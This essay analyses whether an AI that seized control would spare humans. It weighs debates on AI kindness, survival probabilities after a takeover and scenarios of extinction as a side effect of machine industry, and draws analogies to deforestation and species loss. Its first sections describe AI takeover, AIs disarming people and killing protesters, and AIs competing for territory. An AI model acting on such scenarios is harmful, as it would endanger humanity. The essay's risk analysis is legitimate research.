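Christiano bases his case for expecting some concern on human kindness. He defines kindness as caring, at least slightly, whether existing weak agents get what they want, as opposed to enjoying having them around. He thinks people would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. A trillionth is only about $100 a year for all of humanity, and he expects people would spend far more than that on things such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He found that odd, because the one intelligent species observed so far is at least a million times kinder.

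He also argued that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove such a small preference, because an agent that devotes a trillionth of its resources to kindness performs almost exactly as well as one that devotes none. A mind with many disorderly preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. In some ways AI systems are under more pressure to become kind than early humans were, because developers reward them for appearing kind to people and train them to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people.

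Yudkowsky had traced human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano drew the opposite lesson, that if ten separate accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, another kind of mind would probably have had some accidents of its own. He found one opposing argument compelling, which was that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to reason their way past kind habits, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He agreed that kindness would eventually disappear if the training included enough cases in which it was a serious liability.

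Competition among AIs could have the same effect. One participant in a later discussion expected AIs to build successors for many generations, with those best at seizing resources leaving the most descendants, until any slight concern for humans had disappeared. Greenblatt answered that an AI with long-term aims could do whatever competition required and pursue its other preferences afterwards. That works for most minor preferences, such as making beautiful galaxies, but less well for sparing humans, who may all be dead by the time the AI has won.

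Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, in just the right way, they would probably have an enjoyable future. He doubted that slight concern for humans would take that form. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. It might act on what people say they want, or on what their behaviour suggests they want, when they would reject both after more thought. Satisfying a baby's present preferences might mean never letting it grow up.

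Soares was not convinced that humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expected that people who met a young alien species would also try to improve it rather than satisfy its preferences.

Christiano replied that ordinary people who discover that someone hates their help will try to help in another way. Humans can talk, and an AI would not need a theory of their ideal preferences to understand that they object to being killed. In response, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep the people who already exist but warp them, and thought Christiano's argument could support a chance of at least one in a thousand. Christiano seems to me to have the stronger argument about bare survival,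 because the wish to stay alive is easy to understand. Soares's examples are better evidence against the hope that people would live well.

### A selective wish to preserve

*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the hope that AIs would look after humans much as conservationists look after nature. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect AIs to have strange desires of their own and no drive to conserve, but they also argue that a humanlike version of that drive would not be much comfort. Conservation often loses to other goals, but they set this aside because better technology might remove the conflict. They focus instead on what people choose to preserve.

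People rally to save pandas while giant earwigs die out unnoticed, and many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. If they could, many people would at least want to alter the flies so that the victims felt no pain. An AI might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent, and keep a breed of humans altered to lack loneliness or music.

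A companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, distinguishes between an AI that holds all human values with a low weight and one that holds only some of them. The first might give humanity a small but pleasant corner of the universe. An AI that shared every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same excellent day forever. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" leaves open who counts as a person, and an AI that included all animals might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

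The observation about selectivity is sound, and it applies to present conservation as well as to imagined futures. The inference that an AI would edit humans is less secure. People want to change the screwworm fly because of what it does to other animals, and an AI might or might not have a comparable objection to humans. Some motives also favour leaving others alone. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would feel no urge to create humans, but it would avoid harming existing ones. Nobody has shown that this motive is more or less likely than the urge to improve people.

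How humans treat animals is weak evidence about whether an AI would care about humans. It shows that intelligence does not rule out some concern for the powerless, but not how often capable minds have it, because all humans share one evolutionary history. AI systems are connected to that history through the text they learn from, but the text records cruelty as well as kindness, and a system can learn to describe or imitate either without adopting it as an aim. People also devote far more resources to raising animals for food than to protecting them, so a mind that faithfully copied human conduct would not necessarily be safe for those under its power.

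### Estimates of survival after a takeover

The probabilities people give in these arguments are subjective judgements. One commenter on Soares's essay first put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, changed it to a third after a bit more thought, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%.

Greenblatt's estimates are useful because they include the reasoning behind them. They all apply only if a takeover has happened. Deaths "in expectation" are the average number of deaths across the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's likelihood.

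| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% die in expectation |
| AIs that want to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% die in expectation |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% die in expectation |

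The figures for industrial expansion start from an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motivation fails to protect them. The chance that AIs have the motivation and it protects humans is therefore 68% (85% × 80%), rounded to 70% in Redwood Research's notes. Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about, and for the possibility that AIs don't want to expand quickly. These adjustments reduce the chance of mass death from industry to about 25%.

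Greenblatt puts the total chance of extinction at roughly 25%, slightly above the 22% or so that would result if the three causes were independent (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95). In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected deaths to about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's 85% covers both kindness and the possibility that somebody else might give the AI something in return for keeping humans alive. That party could be an alien civilization that the AI meets later, or a partner in acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do the other a favour because they predict that the other will do the same. Habitat loss offers no evidence about how likely such bargains are.

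The first commenter to reply to Greenblatt shared many of the same intuitions but put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. The commenter gave about 1% to preferences acquired in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a many-worlds universe, and 5–10% to various kinds of trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient from 68% to 8–12%, which accounts for most of the difference between concluding that humanity probably survives and concluding that it probably doesn't.

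The commenter's main reason was that an AI would care about actual humans, and not some distorted substitute, only if alignment work went very well. In that case, there would probably be no takeover. This is a good reason not to expect strong concern from an AI that has seized power. The argument is less effective against weak concern, because an AI that cared about people only slightly could still take over if its other aims favoured it.

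Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research notes thought trade was at most 50% likely to save people from something like death, and niceness at most about 25%. They doubted trade because some buyers might pay for a thriving humanity, but others might prefer an unspoiled specimen held in stasis.

Levin, who expects humans to resist, thinks Greenblatt gives too much probability to intermediate death tolls. Hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths low while they function, but deaths can rise steeply once they fail. A society attacked by an AI would therefore tend to defeat it early or lose nearly everyone. Levin estimates a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is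 a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

The argument about failing defences is persuasive for a war, but it doesn't cover an AI that disarms people first and then decides what to do with them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes that kind of future. It argues that humans would likely survive without power if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly, and that the remaining danger of extinction lies in the transition.

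### Rates from other species

Instead of reasoning about an AI's motives, one can count what happened in similar cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathered several reference classes, including past inventions, defective products and known extinction threats. The paper gave the most weight to the arrival of a species much more capable than those around it. Freitas-Groff assumed that AI would act faster than humans have, and adjusted the period of comparison to match.

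The estimates of the share of other species that die out within 50 years of such an arrival range from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7%, and their weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the largest values, is 0.5%. The 67% is the share of genera of very large animals that disappeared after humans reached them, and the share of species is 50%.

The means are so much lower partly because Freitas-Groff counts other clever animals as cases. There are eight species of great ape, and only humans are known to have caused widespread extinctions, so Freitas-Groff divides the 50% by eight in one entry to get 6.25%. Another entry uses the 450 or so species of primate instead, which gives 0.11%. This adjustment is reasonable for estimating what a newly intelligent species typically does, but wrong for judging what follows an AI takeover, because in a takeover the AI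 has already become dominant, as only humans have among the great apes.

Without the division, the answer depends mostly on which animals resemble humanity. Very large animals fared badly, but the projected loss for all mammal species over the next century is about 16%. The figures also combine incidental harm with hunting and disease, and they cover species rather than individuals. Freitas-Groff combined all the reference classes to estimate a mean chance of between 0.03% and 4% that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070, and expected AI to control 16–26% of the resources now available to humans. Freitas-Groff presents these estimates as rough starting points for further argument.

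### Extinction as a side effect of industry

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill humanity. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries grant them legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do almost all paid work and buy most of what the economy produces. Humans become a minority of both voters and customers. In one region after another, farmland comes to earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops. Food runs short, pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming.

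In this story, humans lose the land they depend on, as orangutans do when their habitat is converted to other uses. Food prices have to cover what machines would pay to use the land, and people without wages cannot afford them. The machines deliberately kill violent protesters as pests, but many more people die of hunger.

The story also doesn't need an AI takeover in Greenblatt's sense, because people hand over much of the power through laws, elections and contracts. Greenblatt's 25% therefore leaves out at least some futures of this type. The story is weakest in the period before the famine. People own the farmland at the outset and could refuse to sell it, or their governments could reserve land for food. For the famine to happen, people must first lose their property or political power on a very large scale. Critch and Tsimerman describe how that might happen but do not estimate how likely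 it is.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) argue that a complete case for extinction must explain why a disaster would leave no survivors, as well as how it would start. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, so the case must also show how the damage spreads, why nobody stops it, and why adaptation and recovery fail everywhere, with separate evidence for each step. The paper gives no overall probability.

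By that standard, losing farmland to solar panels could explain famine across most of the world. To explain extinction, panels would also have to cover the remote valleys and islands where they earned little and people could still grow their own food.

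## Satellite and trade records of what destroys habitat

Satellite images show that farmland has replaced most of the forest that people have permanently cleared since 2001. We would expect this if most habitat loss were incidental.

### How researchers map forest loss and its causes

Researchers at the University of Maryland produce one of the two main global records of forest loss, which they update every year from Landsat satellite images. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organization, publishes the results. According to WRI's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained*, an algorithm examines squares of land 30 metres across and registers a loss when at least half the tree cover in a square has gone. Tree cover means woody plants at least five metres tall, so it includes mature oil palm plantations as well as rainforest. Each square can register only one loss, so if a forest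 burned in 2005, grew back and became pasture in 2020, only the fire would appear.

These maps do not show why the trees disappeared. In *Global drivers of forest loss at 1 km resolution* (2024), Sims, Stanimirova and colleagues trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to pick the main cause of loss in each square kilometre. Nine analysts first studied detailed images of thousands of these squares and judged which of seven causes accounted for most of the loss in each: permanent agriculture; shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, use it for a while and then let the trees return; logging and other forest management; wildfire; mining and energy projects; settlements and roads; and natural disturbances such as storms and insect outbreaks. The researchers then trained the network on 6,955 of these squares, using satellite images from several years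 and data on terrain, population, fires and known mines.

To check the results, analysts labelled another 3,574 squares that the researchers had selected separately. The network's accuracy was 90.5% overall, but only 87.4% in Africa and 82.8% in Southeast Asia, the regions where all wild great apes live.

The map's labels can omit important details even when they are correct. Each square gets one cause for the whole period, so if loggers built a road and ranchers then followed it, the map attributes all the loss to whichever group removed more trees. It also puts a company that replaces rainforest with a pulpwood plantation in the same class as one that harvests an old plantation on schedule, although only the first destroys natural forest.

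The choice of categories can change the apparent causes of tree cover loss across a whole continent. An earlier global map, made with 10-kilometre squares, attributed 95% of Africa's tree cover loss to shifting cultivation and 1% to commodity-driven deforestation. Sims and colleagues attributed 39% to shifting cultivation and 54% to permanent agriculture, mining and energy. The results probably differed mainly because the earlier map counted many small permanent farms as shifting cultivation.

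### What replaces the forest

WRI has since extended the causes map to 2025. The world lost about 541 million hectares of tree cover between 2001 and 2025, of which 182 million, or 34%, were lost to land uses that are likely to be permanent. Agriculture caused about 94% of that likely permanent loss, or 172 million hectares, an area larger than Mongolia. In tropical primary rainforest, which is mature forest that nobody has completely cleared in recent history, 60% of the loss was likely to be permanent.

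The causes of tree cover loss differ greatly by region. Permanent agriculture accounts for 72% of the loss in Latin America and 65% in Southeast Asia. In Africa, shifting cultivation accounts for 50% and permanent agriculture for 42%. Logging accounts for 90% of the loss in Europe, where most of the trees grow back, and wildfire for 63% in Russia and the rest of mainland Asia. Mining and energy projects cause slightly less than 1% of the loss worldwide but 30% in Madre de Dios, a gold-mining region of Peru.

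These figures are good evidence that most permanent forest loss comes from people wanting the land. They are weaker evidence of why a particular person wanted it. An analyst can see that pasture replaced forest, but not whether the rancher meant to raise cattle, establish a claim to the land or drive off jaguars. The maps also don't show most hunting, because a hunter can kill every monkey in a forest and leave the trees standing. We therefore can't use satellite data to work out what share of all harm to wildlife is incidental.

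Permanent agriculture includes both soy farms of thousands of hectares and fields that feed one family, so the people who clear forest for it differ in how much they would lose by sparing it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, small-scale shifting cultivation caused 86% of primary forest loss between 2002 and 2025, and many of those farmers had few other ways to feed themselves. A family like that might care deeply about wildlife and still clear the plot. A company that could invest its money elsewhere would lose much less by sparing the forest. A powerful and secure AI would be more like the company, so we can infer little about what it would do from forest that people clear out of need.

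### Current losses and why the figures disagree

Global Forest Watch, WRI's monitoring service, reports that the tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary forest in 2025, 36% less than in 2024 but still 46% more than a decade earlier. Part of the drop is because 2024 was an extreme fire year, but Brazil's non-fire losses also fell by 41%, to their lowest level on record.

The Forest Declaration Assessment, an annual review by a coalition of researchers and civil society organizations, found a smaller improvement worldwide. Its October 2026 edition puts deforestation in 2025 at just over 7 million hectares, down 15% from the year before, according to Muser Press' *Global forest damage continues despite decline in deforestation* (2026). Deforestation has averaged more than 8 million hectares a year since 2021, according to *World Lost More Than 7 Million Hectares of Forest in 2025* (Shah,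 2026). In tropical Latin America and the Caribbean, deforestation had fallen to 33% below its 2018–2020 level. The region lost about 2.5 million hectares in 2025, slightly more than tropical Africa's 2.4 million.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that the world has lost 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation over the past decade, down from 13.6 million in the previous period and 17.6 million before that (UN News, 2025).

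| Measure | Area in hectares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cover loss from any cause, worldwide | 25.5 million | 2025 |
| Deforestation worldwide, Forest Declaration Assessment | Just over 7 million | 2025 |
| Deforestation worldwide, FAO | 10.9 million a year | Average over the past decade |
| Loss of tropical primary forest from any cause | 4.3 million | 2025 |

The largest figure includes all trees lost to fire, wind or logging, and fire alone accounted for 42% of it. Deforestation normally means that people have permanently converted forest to another use, so it excludes most fires and any logging after which the forest regrows. The primary forest figure includes fire but excludes drier tropical forests and younger forests that have regrown after clearing.

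Methods differ as well. FAO compiles reports from national governments, which measure their forests in different ways. In Brazil's official system, people inspect satellite images and mark clear-cut areas of at least 6.25 hectares, about the size of 70 squares in the Maryland data. The system leaves out selective logging and fire.

These differences can even reverse the long-term trend. Pendrill, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the numbers behind agriculture-driven tropical deforestation*, compared the two main global records across the tropics. In the Maryland data, annual tree cover loss rose from 9 million hectares in 2001–2010 to 12 million in 2011–2020. In FAO's data, annual deforestation fell from 14 million hectares to 10 million. Better satellites and algorithms had made small disturbances easier to detect, which would exaggerate the rise in the Maryland data. Some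 countries had also probably overestimated their earlier losses, which would exaggerate the fall in FAO's. Pendrill and colleagues concluded that the available data are too inconsistent to establish the trend. Some of the 46% rise in primary forest loss over the past decade may also reflect better detection.

A forest can also deteriorate as habitat without disappearing. In 2024, about 84.2 million hectares fell into a lower category on an index of how intact the world's forests are, while 18.8 million rose to a higher one. The index reflects roads and other infrastructure, nearby land use and broken connections between patches of forest. It does not count animals, and it misses some of the damage from fire.

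None of these measures covers grasslands, most wetlands, rivers or the sea. If farmers ploughed a treeless savanna instead of clearing a rainforest, deforestation would fall, but these measures would not record the habitat lost by the savanna's animals.

### Land that people clear and do not farm

Pendrill and colleagues reviewed evidence from 87 tropical and subtropical countries for 2011–2015 and estimated that 90–99% of deforestation took place where agriculture was the main driver of forest loss. But only 45–65% of the deforested land became productive farmland within a few years.

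Several things account for the rest. Some people clear forest to strengthen a claim to the land, or in the hope of selling it for more. Others start farms and soon abandon them. Farmers' fires can also spread into forest nobody meant to clear. Finally, incomplete farm records make the productive share look somewhat smaller than it is.

This matters for the cost of sparing a forest, because clearing it may be worth a very different amount to the person who clears it than to everyone else. Suppose clearing a hectare costs $300 and raises its sale price by $500. A speculator makes $200 even if no cattle ever graze there. In that case, keeping the trees would not have reduced the supply of beef, but the speculator would have missed out on the $200.

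An escaped fire is an especially pure case of incidental harm, because the burnt forest may be of no use even to the farmer who lit it. Preventing it would mainly take effort and attention. Such fires are common, which suggests that an agent can do a lot of damage it could have avoided while sacrificing almost nothing. This supports Greenblatt's worry about small priorities that nobody acts on.

Clearing land to claim it is less likely under a single AI, which would have no reason to clear land just to keep others out if it already controlled all of it. Several AIs racing to claim territory might do so, and then even land with little productive value to any of them could be unsafe for the people living on it.

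### Linking a cleared hectare to a buyer

Trade models estimate who consumes the products of cleared land. The first step is to decide what replaced the forest. Satellite maps can identify some crops, such as soy and oil palm, but for many others researchers rely on farm statistics. Suppose a district lost 1,000 hectares of forest while its pasture expanded by 600 hectares and its soy fields by 200. A simple land-balance model would assign 600 hectares of the loss to cattle and 200 to soy, and leave 200 unexplained.

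The next step is to trace the products to their buyers. Suppose soy farmers clear 1,000 hectares in a year and sell $100 million of soy, so each $1 million of soy is linked to 10 hectares of clearing. If chicken farmers in another country spend 30 cents on that soy for every dollar of chicken they sell, then shoppers who buy $10 million of the chicken are responsible, by this method, for 10 × 0.3 × 10 = 30 hectares.

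A real economy has far more links than this. One way to handle them is to record what each industry buys from every other industry, per dollar of its own output, in a table A. If consumers buy a set of goods y, industries must produce y itself, the inputs for y (Ay), the inputs for those inputs (A²y), and so on. The sum is

y + Ay + A²y + … = (I − A)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by the hectares it clears per dollar, and adding up the results, gives the forest loss linked to those purchases. *Global patterns, supply-chain flows, and driving factors of forest loss footprints* combines satellite data with economic accounts to produce estimates of this kind, which it calls forest loss footprints.

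Such estimates average over very different farms, so a buyer whose soy came from century-old fields may be assigned the same share of new clearing as one whose soy came from land that was rainforest last year. A footprint may also overstate how much forest the shoppers would save by giving up chicken. If they stopped buying it, the price of soy might fall a little and someone else might buy most of the soy, in which case they would save far fewer than 30 hectares.

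Wiebe and Wilcove (2025), in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, extended the method to estimate how much of their range forest vertebrates lost between 2001 and 2015 because of consumption in 24 developed countries. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), they combined trade data and satellite maps of deforestation with range maps for more than 7,500 forest-dependent species.

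According to Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025), the rich countries accounted for about 13% of the world's forest habitat loss through their impact abroad, and the United States alone accounted for 3%. Their impact abroad was 15 times their impact at home. Part of that difference comes from the period studied, because countries such as Britain, France and Germany had cleared much of their own forest centuries before 2001.

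A range map shows roughly where a species lives, but not how many animals live there or whether they can still find mates. Losing a tenth of its range might barely affect a common bird but wipe out a monkey species whose last breeding groups lived in that tenth. Range loss therefore shows which species consumers may be putting under pressure, but researchers have to count the animals to learn what happened to them.

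Pendrill and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of agricultural expansion into forests serves demand within the producing countries, especially for beef and cereals. Most of the demand would therefore remain even if everyone in Europe and North America refused to buy anything produced on newly cleared land.

### From a shopper's beef to cleared forest

Pasture accounts for around half of the tropical deforestation that leads to farm production, so beef is a good product to follow. In Brazil, permanent agriculture caused 73% of primary forest loss between 2002 and 2025, largely for soy and cattle. The chain described here is simplified, and one rancher may do several of the jobs in it.

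The supply chain ends with a shopper in São Paulo who wants beef for dinner and compares cuts and prices. The shopper could eat something else, or could pay extra for beef from land cleared long ago if they knew which beef that was. The supermarket earns the difference between what it pays for meat and what it charges. Its managers choose the suppliers and could require proof of where the cattle had been, but many large companies do not go that far. Nitnaware reports in *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* (2026) that only 29% of the major companies in the Forest Declaration Assessment had comprehensive commitments against deforestation.

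The meatpacker profits by selling beef and hides for more than it paid for the cattle. It could refuse animals from newly cleared land, but it may not be able to identify them. A ranch at the edge of the forest can breed calves and sell them to a second ranch, which fattens them on pasture cleared decades ago. If the meatpacker checks only the second ranch, it will find no recent clearing. Colombia recently passed a law requiring cattle to be traceable, so that beef sold there does not come from deforested land.

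The owner of the second ranch earns money from the weight the animals gain and chooses calves mainly by price and condition. The owner of the first ranch earns money from calves and decides whether to extend the pasture into the forest. This owner is the first person in the chain, counting back from the shop, who can save a particular group of monkeys by leaving some trees standing, but they would bear the whole loss. Someone else may already have cleared the land and sold it to the rancher. That person earns money by selling cleared land, so a beef boycott would affect them only by lowering the price of pasture.

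The money at stake might be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a hectare of new pasture yields 50 kilograms of beef a year and earns the rancher $50 in profit. Shoppers could match that profit by paying an extra dollar a kilogram for 50 kilograms of beef from somewhere else. But the money would have to pass through the supermarket, the meatpacker and perhaps another ranch to reach the rancher, who would be paid for not raising cattle. Ordinary beef sales offer no way to make that payment, so the shoppers' dispersed concern would have no effect on the forest.

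Governments can act directly against people who clear land, without relying on retailers. In 2023–2025, Brazil's environmental agency issued 81% more violation notices and 63% more fines than in 2020–2022. Brazil's forest loss fell over the same years, although the timing alone does not show how much of the decline enforcement caused. Companies can drop commitments that become expensive. In early 2026, major soy traders announced plans to leave a voluntary agreement not to buy soy from deforested parts of the Amazon, partly because several states had withdrawn tax incentives from participating companies.

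A fine makes clearing forest less profitable whether or not the rancher cares about monkeys, so voters or officials who care can protect a forest from people who don't. If an AI had taken over, no government could restrain it in this way, so humans' protection would depend on whether the AI itself cared enough about them.

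## Species records: declines, extinctions and extinctions prevented

Biologists track individual species to learn which are at risk. Many of their findings go into the Red List of Threatened Species, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains.

### How the Red List grades risk

Assessors grade species on a scale of least concern, near threatened, vulnerable, endangered, critically endangered, extinct in the wild and extinct. "Threatened" covers the three grades from vulnerable to critically endangered. Assessors list a species as data deficient if they know too little to grade it.

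A species has to meet only one of five criteria to count as threatened. The simplest is the speed of its decline. If its numbers fall by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, the species is vulnerable. A fall of 50% makes it endangered, and a fall of 80% makes it critically endangered. (These thresholds rise to 50%, 70% and 90% when the cause is reversible, well understood and has stopped.) The other criteria are a small, deteriorating range, a small, shrinking population, a tiny population even if it is stable, and a high calculated probability of extinction.

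Assessors can base a species' grade on forecasts as well as counts. According to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026), the fur seal's numbers have halved since 2000, while the penguin's are expected to halve by the 2080s as the sea ice changes. A grade reflects both how fast a species is declining and how close it is to disappearing. A species with millions of members can therefore be endangered if it is declining fast, while a stable one with just over a thousand adults may not count as threatened.

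After the update of 3 December 2026, the Red List covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (28%) are threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). In October 2025, 48,646 of 172,620 species were threatened, also 28%. The number of threatened species therefore rose by almost 2,000 in fourteen months mainly because assessors had looked at more species.

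Nobody knows what share of all species is threatened, because assessors have examined only a small, nonrandom fraction of them. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) therefore gives percentages only for groups in which assessors have covered more than 80% of known species. Birds are one such group, and about 11% of them are threatened (1,256 of 11,185 species), according to NDTV's *New IUCN Red List reveals 48,646 species now at risk of extinction*. In the first global assessment of freshwater snails and mussels, which covered 5,586 species, 44% were threatened. The main dangers, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026), are pollution and the removal of water, especially by farms, which can destroy a mussel's habitat without using the riverbed.

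### Which causes do the most damage

IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature, concluded in its 2019 global assessment that changes in land use had done the most damage on land and in fresh water since 1970. At sea, the leading cause was direct exploitation, chiefly fishing. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues statistically analysed the literature review they had carried out for that assessment.

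The team screened 45,162 studies and used the 163 that compared at least two of five causes: land or sea use change, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. This requirement matters because researchers study climate change more than the other causes, so simply counting papers would have raised its rank. The team then ranked all five causes by combining the results of these pairwise comparisons, a method that doesn't require every cause to have been compared directly with every other.

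Land and sea use change came first overall and direct exploitation second, but the gap between them was too small to rule out chance. Pollution came third. On land alone, land-use change was clearly ahead of exploitation, while at sea exploitation came first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against the overall order. In Africa and the Americas, exploitation ranked above land use, although the differences between regions were not statistically significant and Africa had the fewest studies. The ranking also doesn't show how much of the total damage each cause is responsible for, because a cause would come first whether it was always slightly worse than the others or always ten times worse.

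The five categories only partly match the division between incidental and deliberate harm. Jaureguiberry and colleagues count logging as exploitation, along with hunting, but a logger wants the tree, and the harm to a monkey that lived in it is incidental. So is the harm to a turtle that drowns in a shrimp net. Pollution and climate change are also side effects, as are most invasions by introduced species, such as rats that ships carry to islands. Hunting, fishing and the wildlife trade are the main forms of harm in which people want the animal itself. Nobody has calculated an overall share, but on land incidental harm probably accounts for most of the damage, and for more than maps of cleared land can show.

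### Fewer animals and fewer species

According to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025), more than half of the world's bird species are in decline, though only about a ninth are threatened. The Wildlife Society's *Half of world's bird species in decline* names habitat loss from deforestation, agriculture and logging as the main cause. In *Decline of the North American avifauna* (2019), Rosenberg, Dokter and colleagues estimated that the United States and Canada had 2.9 billion fewer birds than in 1970, a fall of 29%. Very few species disappeared over that period, so counting only extinctions would have missed almost all of the loss.

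Ecologists can estimate how many species a shrinking habitat will keep from the species–area relation,

S = cAᶻ,

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants that ecologists fit to surveys. Larger areas hold more species because they contain more kinds of habitat and support bigger populations. If the area shrinks from A₀ to A₁, c cancels out, and the share of species that remains is (A₁/A₀)ᶻ. Ecologists often take z to be about 0.25. If a tenth of the habitat is left, the share of species that remains is 0.1⁰·²⁵, or about 56%.

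| Habitat left | Species kept if z = 0.15 | Species kept if z = 0.25 | Species kept if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 56% | 45% |
| 1% | 50% | 32% | 20% |

Suppose 100 species live only in one forest, and people clear 90% of it. With z at 0.25, the formula implies that 56 species survive and 44 die out. If each remaining hectare supports as many animals as before, 90% of the animals are gone. Both sides in the exchange about monkeys could have cited this forest, one for the 90% loss and the other for the 56 surviving species.

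*Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (He and Hubbell, 2011) describes a flaw in using the formula to predict extinctions. Surveyors exploring a forest record a species when they find one individual, but people clearing the forest don't eliminate the species until they reach the last one. Eliminating a species therefore usually requires clearing more area than surveyors need to search to find it, so using the same curve to predict extinctions as habitat shrinks exaggerates the immediate losses.

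Later losses have the opposite effect. A species may survive the clearing in numbers too small to last, then die out over decades through inbreeding, disease or a few bad breeding seasons. Ecologists call these delayed losses extinction debt. Brooks, Pimm and Oyugi (1999) studied birds in forest fragments in Kenya and estimated that a fragment of about 1,000 hectares loses half of its doomed species in roughly 50 years. At that rate, if all 44 doomed species in the example survived the clearing, 22 would die out in the first 50 years and 11 in the next 50. The remaining 11 would still be alive after a century but would be unlikely to last. People could save some of them by letting the forest grow back soon enough.

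Eastern North America offers a test of the formula. Settlers cleared much of its forest, yet only four of its about 200 bird species died out, and sceptics concluded that the formula predicted far too many extinctions. Pimm and Askins (1995) replied that at most 28 of those species lived only in that region, and that the rest could survive elsewhere whatever happened to the eastern forest. Applied to those 28 species and the greatest extent of clearing, the formula predicted slightly fewer extinctions than occurred. The test is imperfect because hunters killed vast numbers of passenger pigeons, one of the four extinct species.

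Extinction debt could also apply to a surviving group of humans. An AI that cared only whether humans still existed might leave a group too small or too poorly supplied to last, and decades could pass before it became clear that the AI's concern was not enough to prevent extinction.

### What the recorded extinctions show

Habitat loss is the main threat to species today, but it did not cause most of the extinctions on record. In a 2025 study, Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where invasive species were the usual cause, according to Stolte's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025). People had brought rats, pigs and goats, which ate the native animals and plants or competed with them. On continents, habitat loss was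 the leading cause, and Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes.

Saban and Wiens also found that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) peaked about a century ago and have fallen since. Past extinctions were poor predictors of which groups are at risk now. Extinctions from habitat loss have become more common over time, while those from invasive species and overharvesting have become rarer. Wiens attributes the overall slowdown partly to conservation. Another reason is that many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct.

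The record is therefore weaker evidence about habitat conversion than its length might suggest. Most of these extinctions were still incidental harm, from which people gained very little. Nobody profited from the rats that reached Hawaii, and sailors could have kept many islands free of rats at modest expense if they had known and cared enough.

Saban and Wiens had already drawn criticism for an earlier article, which questioned whether the world was entering a sixth mass extinction, commonly defined as the loss of 75% of species. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine objected to how the pair calculated the rate of loss. About 300 mollusc species are known to be extinct out of roughly 6,000 that assessors have evaluated, or 5%. Dividing the same 300 by, say, 80,000 known mollusc species gives a rate below 0.4%, but this assumes that none of the unevaluated species are extinct.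 Wiens and Saban answered with a letter, *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025).

The critics are right that the low figure is a minimum. The 5% figure could be too high if assessors started with the most threatened groups, so the true rate is probably between the two. Whether to call the losses a "mass extinction" matters less here, because both sides accept that they are serious and that the threats have changed.

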